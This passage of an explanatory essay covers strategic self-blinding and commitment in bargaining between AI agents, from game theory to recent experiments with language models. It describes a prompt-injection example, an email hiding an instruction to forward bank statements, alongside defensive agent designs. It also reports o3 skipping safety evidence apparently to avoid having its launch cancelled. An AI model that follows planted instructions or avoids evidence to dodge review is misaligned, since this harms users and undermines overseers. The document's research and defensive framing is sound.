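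Making clashes less harmful may make agents more willing to risk them. In the earlier example, suppose a clash left each AI with 3 rather than nothing. If both rushed, each would average 5 - 2w, which is more than the 2 it would get by studying while its rival rushed, however likely a clash was. Both would then always rush. They would lose less from each clash but could clash more often. An agent that foresaw this might refuse the arrangement. DiGiovanni lists damage to other parties' incentives to agree among the main risks, along with early commitments that rule out such improvements altogether. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing AI models for willingness to make such commitments.

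Agents may also commit before they learn more in order to secure mutually beneficial deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some of these deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future. Suppose one of two countries will end up with 100 and the other with nothing, each is equally likely to win, and both would prefer a certain 50. They can agree to share now, but once one knows it will win, it has no reason to sign. A country that wants the deal could therefore gain by visibly declining to consult an accurate forecast, because the other might not trust an offer from a country that had seen it. Because the deal benefits both sides, neither has a reason to avoid hearing the offer, as it might with a threat.

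### Thinking about rivals last

An agent that commits early to avoid learning about its rivals also gives up everything else it could have learned. Kokotajlo suggests that the agent instead keep thinking but put off considering what potentially hostile agents might do. It would first study bargaining in general and adopt a strategy with good properties, and only then consider what particular adversaries were likely to have committed to. He treats this as a way of managing hazardous information, and hopes that agents will be clever enough to do something like it before they stumble on too much information about each other.

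This self-blinding is narrow and temporary, since the agent keeps its sensors, its memory and most of its reasoning. In the example with 10 to divide, an AI that postponed looking at its rival could study as carefully as it liked without being talked down to 2. It would then hold out for 5, so the rival would gain by demanding 8 only if it thought the chance of the AI holding out was below 3/8.

The boundary may be hard to keep. An agent can't get far in studying bargaining without considering what other bargainers would do, and a general conclusion such as "most agents in this position demand two-thirds" already contains much of what it meant to avoid learning. A more capable agent could more easily infer the rest without trying to. The agent also has to recognise which thoughts to avoid without thinking them through. A rival may find it difficult to verify that the agent has avoided the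 subject, since the agent has no discarded sensor to show and could return to the subject at any time.

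## Ignoring what one sees: alternatives to a damaged sensor

An agent that puts off thinking about its rivals can't prove it by showing them a discarded sensor, but perhaps it doesn't need to. A rival's commitment works by getting the agent to respond as the rival wants, so an agent that reliably didn't respond to commitments could leave its cameras on. A victim known to refuse threats is as well protected as one known to be deaf, and can still hear warnings and offers.

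### Parfit's threat-ignorer

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit presents the threat-ignorer as the answer to the threat-fulfiller. In his example, two people share a desert island. Both are transparent, and neither ever knowingly does what will be worse for himself. One has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he turns himself into a threat-fulfiller. He forces the other to work for him by repeatedly threatening to set off the bomb. His only limit is that he must leave his slave a life worth living, because otherwise the slave would have no reason to give in. Killing the threat-fulfiller wouldn't help, since the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number.

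The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, as long as the master can see the change. The master then knows that a threat would fail and that he would carry it out anyway, leaving him worse off too, so he stops threatening. There is still some chance, e, that he makes another threat. If freedom is worth 100 to the slave, slavery 10 and death 0, becoming a threat-ignorer is worth 100(1 - e), which is better than slavery whenever e is below 0.9. Parfit thinks the risk would be small, so changing is in the slave's interest.

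The plan works only because the master, as Parfit remarks, has foolishly not threatened in advance to disregard any such change. If he had, the slave would have acted too late, like a driver who puts on a blindfold after the other driver has thrown the steering wheel out of the window.

Parfit then has the master forget for a moment that his slave has changed and demand a coconut under the usual threat. The slave refuses, and both die. Parfit holds that this refusal is irrational, because the slave knows it will be disastrous for him and better for no one. He argues that it can be rational to make yourself believe that a way of acting is rational even if it is not.

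Parfit assumes that the slave couldn't become a threat-ignorer without changing his beliefs about rationality. If the slave still agreed with Parfit, he would hand over the coconut, and the master would know it. A deaf slave, however, can keep believing that he should always do what is best for himself, because he never hears about the coconut and so never has to act against that belief.

Kokotajlo has suggested how an AI might acquire a similar disposition. It would check every action it was considering with a classifier that recognises when someone is exploiting the AI, and reject any action the classifier flagged. A rival with a detailed simulation of the AI could search for kinds of exploitation that the classifier misses. Kokotajlo replies that the classifier could count the search itself as exploitation, so the rival would succeed only if the AI didn't know about the simulation. The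 AI would still be vulnerable to rivals who committed to punishing refusal before learning what sort of agent they would face. It would refuse them, and they would punish it, as the master did.

### Agents that judge the policy and not the act

An updateless agent has a reason to refuse that Parfit's slave lacked. The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average and a policy of not paying is worth nothing. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best before the toss, so it pays even though it can see that the coin landed heads.

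The same reasoning gives driver B an alternative to the blindfold. Suppose B sees A lock its steering, and goes straight anyway with probability s. Locking then earns A an average of 1 - 11s. Suppose also that if A doesn't lock, the two play the mixed equilibrium and each gets -0.1. Locking is then worse for A if s is even slightly above 1/10. If A can tell that this is B's policy, A won't lock, and B gets -0.1 instead of -1. The blindfold gave B the same payoff in the mixed equilibrium, but a B that can still see can also go straight and get +1 if A swerves early.

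The policy also has the blindfold's main drawback. If A locks its steering regardless, B averages about -1.9, when it could have had -1 by always swerving. Let g be the chance that A is this stubborn. B gains from the policy only if

$$-1.9g - 0.1(1-g) > -1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad g < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Yudkowsky therefore thinks that updateless agents have no use for self-blinding. He writes that they "never need to remain ignorant of anything", because they react to news as their past selves would have wanted. He allows one exception, where another agent accepts some loss to punish them merely for having learned something.

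He was commenting on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 post by the researcher Martín Soto. Soto accepts that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but he thinks it is hard to decide which of its actions should depend on what it learns. The more they depend on a rival's behaviour, the better the agent can adapt, and the more the rival can gain by manipulating it. Soto argues that no rule settles this for every agent, because the answer depends on what the agent believed at the start. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't solve the problem, because a rival can also exploit that decision if it draws on everything the agent has learned, and the agent is back to relying on its early beliefs if it draws on none of it.

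Those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose each driver initially thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other will go straight. Each then expects 0.45 from going straight and -0.05 from swerving, so each adopts a policy of going straight whatever it sees. They crash even though they can see each other perfectly the whole time. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes the general point that two updateless agents who refuse to let their demands depend on each other's are again playing simultaneous Chicken.

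One of Soto's readers proposed a compromise: an agent would ignore its observations but make full use of its own calculations, so it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto doubts that the line between observing and calculating is sharp. He also sees no guarantee that other agents would respect it, because an agent that responds to whatever it can work out about its rivals can be exploited by any rival that commits early and relies on the agent to deduce the commitment.

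Soto thinks such bargaining problems may stay hard for superintelligent agents, although many people expect these agents to solve them easily. As a system gets better at Go, it can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself. He thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy, because smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate and also better ways to take a larger share.

### Refusing some of the time

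Yudkowsky has a specific reply to unfair demands, which is milder than Parfit's. Two agents have to divide 10, and one of them demands an amount d. The other can accept or leave both with nothing, and considers an even split fair. If it accepts with probability p, the demander averages pd. The responder wants this to be less than the 5 that a fair demand would have brought, so it chooses

$$p < \frac{5}{d}.$$

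Against a demand for 6, it accepts with probability just under 5/6.

| Demand | Responder accepts with probability | Demander averages | Responder averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | just under 5/6 | just under 5 | about 3.3 |
| 8 | just under 5/8 | just under 5 | about 1.3 |
| 9 | just under 5/9 | just under 5 | about 0.6 |

Committing early doesn't help the demander, because the probability of refusal depends on the size of the demand, not its timing. Driver B's one-in-ten probability of refusing comes from the same calculation. In both cases, the agent refuses just often enough to make the other side's move unprofitable.

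A responder must see the demand to use the sliding scale. In the game that Poulsen and Roos studied, a responder who had refused to look would ask for 5, so a proposer who had asked for 6 would leave both with nothing. With the sliding scale, asking for 1 too many destroys the deal only about one time in six. The scale also makes honest disagreements less harmful. When the two AIs with different standards divided 100 units of energy, A considered 67 its fair share and B thought A should have 50. If A made the offer, B would accept it with probability just under 50/67, or about 75%, so the two would fight a quarter of the time instead of always.

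Yudkowsky's critics mostly doubt that this settles the problem for agents in general. Dai says he can't see how to extend the reasoning from one simple game to a decision theory. He finds it plausible that agents will keep trying to win the race by being as clever as they can, with some trading and cooperation.

Others point out that a rival can use the same tactic. The responder adopts its rule to teach demanders that 5 is fair. A demander could adopt its own rule of asking for 7, dealing with anyone who is certain to accept, and walking away from everyone else. A responder that adapted to this rule would accept the demand and get 3, which is better than nothing. Each rule works if the other side adapts, but if neither does, there is no deal. Yudkowsky answers that sufficiently smart agents won't play a game in which the more sophisticated side wins, and that he would refuse anyone who tried.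 His critics reply that refusing hurts the demander, but the responder also loses what it would have received.

DiGiovanni argues that a fair policy prevents conflict only if nearly all capable bargainers adopt it, or if the others choose their policies in response to it. He thinks neither assumption is safe. The fair agent has deliberately made its policy independent of its rival's, so it can't rule out that the rival has done the same.

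### Commitments that wait for the other side

A conditional commitment relies even more on sight. Suppose two agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and each submits a program that reads the other's code before moving. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both agents submit this program, each gets 3. An agent that altered its program to defect would get 1 instead, because the other program would detect the change and defect too. DiGiovanni stresses that this needs no exotic decision theory, since each program just reads the other and reacts.

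Requiring an exact match is fragile, because one stray character would stop two otherwise identical programs from cooperating. Researchers have designed sturdier programs that either simulate the other program or look for a proof that it will cooperate. A more serious limit is that these programs work only where both sides already want the same outcome. In Chicken, each driver could write a program that cooperates only with programs that let it win, and if both did this, the drivers would crash.

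A protocol called Boomerang is meant to handle commitments that clash because neither side saw the other's in time. It requires a shared registry, such as the Ethereum network or an international body, that records when each commitment arrives. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and its maker can cancel it before then. The maker submits a final decision as a cryptographic hash, which hides the decision until the maker publishes it. Whoever committed later can make this decision depend on what the earlier party decides.

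An example given with the protocol uses its own payoffs for Chicken: each driver gets −100 in a crash, the winner gets 10 and a driver who swerves gets −20. One second after the start, Alice commits to going straight. Bob, who hasn't seen this, does the same a second later. Ordinarily they would be certain to crash. With a one-minute delay, Bob has time to notice Alice's commitment, and he sends in a sealed decision to cancel his own if she doesn't cancel hers. Alice keeps her commitment, so she gets 10 and Bob gets −20.

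An extra rule would let Alice's decision depend on a later offer from Bob. Both could then stop their cars, with Bob paying Alice 1 and publicly admitting that she is the tougher driver. Bob would end up with -1 and Alice with 11.

The delay lets Bob see again before he is bound, but the protocol also depends on keeping final decisions secret until the period ends. If Alice could prove before then that she would never cancel, her commitment would already be binding. The rules therefore let anyone cancel the commitment if they learn a final decision too soon. Alice might get around this by announcing her decision and having a trusted agent seal and submit it for her.

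Boomerang still leaves agents racing to register, since the first to do so has the advantage. Bob might also go straight anyway, hoping that Alice will back down. The author expects the hardest part to be getting agents to use the registry at all. An agent that can bind itself elsewhere without a delay has a reason to do so.

### Making the clash less destructive

Agents that can neither avoid seeing each other's commitments nor agree on what is fair might still agree to make a clash less harmful. This is the idea behind safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. An ordinary compromise can be hard to agree on. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates this with a choice between Chicken and a game that pays both players $5. The better choice depends on how the two would have played Chicken, and if each expects to win, they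 may never agree to a compromise.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) avoid the question in a version of Chicken where player 2 can also concede. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | -9, -9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

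Player 2 would never concede, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff, so the players would miss the outcome with the highest total. They therefore first commit to letting slips of paper determine what they do. Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a slip, and they reveal the slips together. If player 1's slip reads "dare" and player 2's reads "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3, which leaves player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. If both slips read "dare", a lottery decides whether both dare or both swerve.

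| | Player 2 writes "dare" | Player 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 writes "dare"** | -2, -2 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every outcome is at least as good for both players as the matching outcome in the original game, so they don't have to agree on who would have won. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so daring is no more attractive than before. In both games a player should swerve if it thinks the chance that the other will dare is above one in six. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's guarantee depends on their assumption that people will play two games with the same structure in the same way, but real players might well become bolder when the worst result is -2 instead of -9.

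The method can't improve the simpler Chicken of the earlier sections. In each of three of its four outcomes, the two players' payoffs add up to 0, the highest total available, so improving one of these outcomes for either player means taking from the other. Any rescaling that leaves payoffs of +1, 0 and -1 unchanged also leaves the -10 unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld get round this by having the players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what is written on the slips.

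*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes a different approach, called renegotiation, in which the agents' programs bargain as they otherwise would, then replace a wasteful result with a better one. Suppose two AIs have each committed to demanding 60% of some resource. Either would have received 40% by giving in, so the programs could award each 40% instead of starting a war. But making conflict less damaging can encourage bolder demands, as in the race to commit, so the other agent may decline to renegotiate.

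In an April 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni therefore looks for conditions under which a partner would be willing to join the scheme. One candidate is that an AI must make the same demands whether or not its partner joins. This may not be enough, because an AI that expects most partners to join could demand 60% from everyone, when it would have demanded only 50% from a partner it knew would stay out. Agents might also insist on different schemes, which would recreate the original dispute.

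The agenda's other main example is the surrogate goal. An agent builds a successor that also cares about something else, slightly more than about what the agent values, so that threats will target that instead. The victim who holds 100 could hand its affairs to a successor that minds the destruction of a worthless token slightly more than the loss of 80. The successor gives in as readily as the victim would have, so the threatener can still collect its 40. But if a threat fails and the threatener carries it out, the victim loses only the token and keeps 100 instead of 20. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. A developer who, for safety, forbids an AI to change its values could accidentally rule out surrogate goals.

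### What a rival would have to check

A rival can verify a blindfold by checking whether the agent can see at that moment. To rely on an agent that ignores threats, the rival has to know what the agent would do if threatened, which is hard to observe without threatening it. Parfit could set this problem aside because he assumed his islanders were transparent, meaning that each could tell how the other was disposed to act.

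A victim that hears threats but claims to ignore them also has more to gain by faking its stubbornness. In the example of the victim who holds 100, giving in saves the victim 40 once the threatener has committed itself, but only a victim that hears the threat can give in. The threatener makes its threat unless it is at least 80% sure that it will get nothing, whether because the victim is deaf or because it is stubborn. Deafness therefore protects the victim if an inspection leaves the threatener 95% sure that the victim's only receiver is gone, but stubbornness doesn't if a study of the victim's program leaves the threatener only 70% sure that the victim would refuse.

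A sliding scale of refusals is even harder to demonstrate. A responder that accepts demands for 6 with probability 5/6 will accept ten in a row about 16% of the time, so a rival could watch it for a long time without learning that it ever refuses. If the responder were a short program, the rival could find out by reading the code, provided it knew that this was the program in use. Today's AI systems are networks of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what a system would do in every negotiation.

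Some promises concern what an agent would have done under other circumstances. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs, Friendly and Clippy, could agree on a procedure for settling incompatible demands, but Clippy fears that Friendly will ask for more once a clash is less dangerous. Friendly can promise to ask for no more than it would have if Clippy had stayed out of the agreement, but to prove this it must show what it would have demanded if it had held different beliefs. The agenda asks whether a surrogate goal could avoid this problem, because others might only have to verify that the AI's goal had changed. The token games in Sauerberg's earlier work use commitments that others can verify afterwards by comparing what the players did with what the slips required.

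Limited blinding could help here too. If Friendly had to submit its demand before finding out whether Clippy would take part, it couldn't raise the demand in response. Clippy would only have to verify the time of submission and what Friendly could have known by then, not understand how Friendly reasons. But Friendly could still demand more if it guessed that Clippy was likely to join.

Physical blinding is easier to prove than a disposition to ignore a dangerous message when the message can arrive through only one channel, the rival can inspect that channel, and the agent can't work out the message for itself. The agent must also blind itself before the message arrives, or it would have to prove that it had deleted the message. Blinding proves little about an agent that has many sensors and network connections or can predict its rival by reasoning. Such agents, and those that need their sight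 for other things, would do better with a verifiable disposition to ignore the message.

Blinding suits the self-driving van that folds away its side camera, because the drivers beside it have a few seconds to decide and can see the camera but not the software. A company whose vans met the same drivers every day might instead earn a reputation for never giving way, while keeping every camera working. But its vans would still have to brake for a driver who really hadn't noticed them, so other drivers could make the vans give way by pretending not to look.

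## What tests and deployed AI systems show so far

No published experiment appears to have let a language model choose whether to see a rival's move, demand or threat, so nobody knows whether today's AI systems would blind themselves for strategic reasons. The question may soon matter in practice. Companies already use AI agents internally and with customers, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, expect these agents to deal increasingly with the agents of other organisations, including unknown ones.

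Researchers could build a direct test from the game that Poulsen and Roos used with people, by letting a model refuse to see its rival's demand. The experimenter would tell the rival about any refusal before the rival made its demand in one version, and keep the refusal secret in the other. A model that refused more often when its rival would find out would show some sign of strategic self-blinding, while one that refused equally often in both versions might just be saving effort. Existing studies give models either a choice about looking or a rival, but not both.

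### A choice about looking, but no rival

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four models to decide whether to launch products such as medical or fraud-detection systems. Before launching, a model could inspect safety evidence or skip it. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a cancelled launch earned nothing. When a named report was available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%.

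The models looked much more often when a problem would be serious. For o3, the rate rose from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for severe ones. The likelihood of a problem had much less effect. If any problem would make the launch fail, and p is the probability of a problem, launching without looking earns 100 - 250p points on average, and launching only after a clean report earns 100 - 100p. Looking first therefore gains 150p points over launching without looking, which is 15 points if p is 10% and 105 points if p is 70%. Yet raising the stated probability from 10% to 70% increased the rate of looking by at most 21 percentage points, even though the models nearly always justified their choices by weighing expected gains and losses.

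In a smaller experiment with 50 selected scenarios, all four models always looked when looking carried no penalty and had no further consequences, which is the right choice under the theorem about lone agents. When looking carried a 60-point penalty, Opus 4.8 still looked 72% of the time, but the other three each looked at most a third of the time.

Tafveez also tested a case where looking was free but created a duty to fix any problem and could get the launch delayed or cancelled. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still always looked, but Sonnet 4.6 looked 90% of the time and o3 only 40%. Without the threat of cancellation, o3's rate rose back to 86%, so it seems to have been avoiding the threat to its payoff more than the duty.

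This result for o3 partly resembles driver B's problem, because looking could trigger a harmful reaction. But the prompt fixed that reaction in advance, and no rival adjusted its choice to what the model could see. The pattern was also unstable. In the main experiment, a warning that asking for the report might lead to a review and cancellation made three of the models look almost every time, and o3 also looked more often.

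A test with a rival would need careful wording. Among decisions that Tafveez selected as likely to be sensitive, between 48% and 80% of refusals became inspections when scattered background records were replaced with a named report to search for. The models' explanations would also be little help in finding a motive. None of the reasons they gave for skipping the evidence counted as strategic ignorance, but Tafveez warns that this can't rule out such a motive, because the explanations often left out factors that had changed the decision.

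An agent may also fail to use information it never tried to avoid. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) examines agents that come across a ready-made solution to their task and don't use it. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, the agents didn't even mention the solution in more than 96% of these cases. No agent on any benchmark rejected a solution because it looked like a trap. So when an agent passes over a rival's message, observers should suspect inattention before strategy.

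### Planners that never read untrusted text

Engineers already design AI agents in which the part that makes the plan can't see what outsiders write. They do this to prevent prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. A language model receives these instructions as text, just like its user's instructions, and may follow them.

One defence is to have the agent plan before it reads. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a pattern in which a planner turns the user's objective into a series of steps and an executor carries them out. The executor can be a smaller model or ordinary code.

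*SPA* (2026) presents a strict version in which software checks the plan and then follows it exactly. If a step involves untrusted text, a separate "quarantined" model processes it. This model receives only the inputs for that step, can't use any tools, and must answer in a preset format. The system still treats its answer as untrusted.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the date of a dinner in a friend's email and add it to a calendar. The planner writes three steps: fetch the email, extract the date, create the entry. If someone has hidden an instruction in the email to forward the user's bank statements, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But that model can only return a date, and the plan has no forwarding step, so the attacker can at most put a false date in the calendar.

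This restriction makes the agent less flexible. If the friend writes "book whichever restaurant has a table", the agent can't add a booking step after reading it. It has to leave the job undone or ask the user for a new instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) presents such limits as intentional. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. It also argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models.

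The designers, not the agent, chose this blindness. It also protects the agent differently from Schelling's deafness. Ignoring a planted instruction carries no penalty, so the blindness works even if the attacker doesn't know about it. But if a blackmailer emailed a demand for payment by noon and the plan had no payment step, the agent couldn't pay, and a blackmailer who didn't know this might carry out the threat.

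Prompt injection also shows where the theorem about lone agents can fail in practice. The proof assumes that an agent can read something and still act as if it hadn't. Language models can't reliably do this with planted instructions, so a planner can do worse by reading them even if nobody else changes their behaviour because of what it can see. Designers would have less reason to shield the planner if models could reliably ignore such text.

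Current coding agents mostly lack this kind of shield. According to *PlanTwin* (2026), their main protection is a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that the agent's actions can reach. The planning model still commonly sees the raw files within those limits. As in most of Schelling's examples, the designers have restricted the agent's options without restricting its information.

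### Buyers that forget what they don't buy

Selling information is subject to Arrow's paradox, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow. A buyer can't tell what a secret is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay. A seller who expects this keeps the secret hidden, and the sale may never happen.

An AI buyer might be able to forget a secret after inspecting it, which a human buyer can't do at will. Schlegel and Sun suggest that several copies of a language model could each hold private information, check one another's reasoning for leaks, and commit to forgetting the exchange. They cite 2024 work by Rahaman and colleagues as evidence that AI agents can narrow the gap between what buyers and sellers know. They add that a seller still needs some assurance that the buyer won't exploit what it has inspected.

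Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose to provide this assurance with trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor. The seller's agent takes the invention into the sealed area, and the buyer's agent enters with a spending limit. They examine the invention and bargain over it. If both accept a price, the hardware releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller. If they don't reach a deal, the hardware deletes the session.

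Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment, but only 40 if the inventor develops it alone. Without the sealed area, the buyer could take whatever the inventor revealed and pay nothing. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and keeps 40, and the buyer gets 0. Inside the sealed area, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the buyer pays the inventor 70 and gains 30.

The buyer gains 30 by making itself unable to keep what its agent has learned. This is a form of self-blinding, because the promise to forget changes what the seller is willing to show. But the person or company that sends the agent, not the agent itself, decides whether it enters the sealed area and whether it forgets.

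Because the hardware might be broken into, Stephenson and colleagues would divide the secret among several providers, so that none could read it alone. Suppose each provider that breaks in has a 20% chance of leaving a trace, and would lose $10 million if it did. By their formula, a single provider can safely guard a secret worth up to $2.5 million. If three providers would have to collude, and a trace left by one would expose them all, the limit rises to about $28.6 million. The seller of a more valuable invention would reveal only part of it.

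The hardware doesn't have to slow an AI agent down much. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which the protected mode of Nvidia's Hopper chips changed performance by no more than 7%.

### Whether AI sellers trust the promise

A buyer gains from promising to forget only if sellers reveal more as a result. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether they do, using ten models as sellers' agents. Each model answered a buyer's question about an invention after learning that it was either in an ordinary setting or in a sealed area that would delete everything if there was no deal. In some runs, it also received the result of an attestation, the certificate meant to confirm the sealed area. Another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The table gives the averages over 2,000 runs.

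| What the seller's agent is told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| There is no sealed area | 0.303 |
| There is a sealed area, with no proof | 0.445 |
| There is a sealed area, and the attestation passes | 0.468 |
| There is a sealed area, but the attestation fails | 0.091 |

A buyer's promise to forget raised disclosure by 0.165 when it came with proof and by 0.142, or 86% as much, when it didn't. A buyer could have gained almost as much by making the promise falsely, while keeping the information. The forgetful pharmacy had the same incentive until its customers understood the trick. A more suspicious seller would ask why a buyer that could prove the deletion hadn't done so.

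Individual models differed widely from the averages when the attestation passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed more than it did on the claim alone, with its score rising from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed about 71% less. When the attestation failed, all ten models revealed 40% to 99% less than on the claim alone. Because the models reacted much more consistently to a failed attestation than to a passed one, a buyer that really could forget would need to know which model it was dealing with before expecting to benefit.

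The experiment didn't use a real sealed area, and the models had nothing to lose. Disclosure is also an indirect measure of trust. Some models may have revealed less after a successful check because the mention of security made them cautious.

Bottazzi and Park also compared two versions of the board game Diplomacy, in which players depend on negotiated alliances. They expected language models to form more and stronger alliances if secrets shared in failed talks would be deleted. The models instead formed fewer and weaker ones and exchanged fewer messages. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models didn't recognise the protection they had. If so, forgetting brought no strategic benefit because the other players didn't adjust to it.

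### Hiding a threat from the model that answers it

AI agents can also respond to threats without knowing exactly what was threatened. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried this as a way to give an agent a surrogate goal, a harmless target for threats like the worthless token described earlier. Their agent tries to stop people from burning money, so a rival can threaten to burn $100 of its own instead of threatening to spend it on advertisements attacking the user's business.

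The rival has no reason to switch to the harmless threat unless the agent is as likely to give in to it as to the harmful one. But a model that knows the threat is harmless might be more inclined to refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore divided the task into three steps. The model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the message as an ordinary threat, then answers the rewritten message in a fresh context with no record of the original.

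The agent's ignorance is strategic because it helps keep the agent's response the same for both threats. But the programmers arranged it, and the agent still receives the demand, losing only the knowledge that the threatened harm isn't real.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this on 101 scenarios with models from 2023 and 2024. The three-step method matched the models' usual responses to threats much better than a simple instruction to adopt the surrogate goal did. Additional training worked about as well without hiding the original threat, but it had more side effects. In situations where money might be burned but nobody was making a threat, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The experiment doesn't show how much the hiding contributed to these results, since the method also broke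 the task into easier parts.

In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others often gave in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The experimenters had to rewrite their prompts to get more varied and sensible responses. A model that gives in to almost anything could benefit from not hearing threats, but the trials didn't offer that option. Not hearing them would do little for a model that never gives in, as long as its rivals know how it behaves.

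### Commitments and bargains in full view

Some AI agents have learned to make binding commitments. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents by trial and error in games with three stages. Each agent first proposes an action for itself. All the agents then see the proposals and decide whether to commit to them. If everyone commits, the environment makes them carry out their proposals. If anyone refuses, each agent chooses its action freely.

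In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, once both agents have proposed to cooperate, each gets 3 if both commit. If either refuses, they go back to the ordinary game, where both defect and get 1, so committing is in each agent's interest. Zhu and colleagues report that their agents earned more than agents trained by several other methods, often because they had learned to make commitments that benefited everyone.

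These agents couldn't decline to see a proposal, and they had little reason to want to. A commitment takes effect only if everyone agrees, so no agent can bind itself alone and leave the others to adapt, as a driver does by throwing out the steering wheel. The designers also made agents ignore failed proposals and choose their actions from the current state of the game. In Chicken, an agent that proposed to go straight could therefore gain nothing from its rival having seen the proposal. The experiment shows that agents can learn to use a safe form of commitment, but it can't show whether they would learn to avoid seeing a dangerous one.

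Bargaining tests with language models have the same gap. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had various models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. The models' choices varied with the stakes and with whether the opponent was a human or an AI. According to BFI's summary of the study, also titled *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), some models kept as much as they could when proposing and accepted tiny amounts when responding. Others rejected low offers, as people often do, and some gave away considerably more than half.

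A model that accepts tiny amounts resembles Kokotajlo's coward, and might do better in some games if it could publicly refuse to see a demand. A model that rejects low offers already has some protection even when it sees the demand. But a responder in the ultimatum game has to see the offer, so the game doesn't test whether either model would choose not to.

A language model that blinded itself would still have to convince its rival that it had done so. Some of the models that Shi and colleagues studied treated announcements as cheap talk, and might treat "I have not seen your demand" the same way. Proof from secure hardware might persuade some models, but in Bottazzi and Park's experiment, three of the ten models revealed less when given the proof than when given only the claim.
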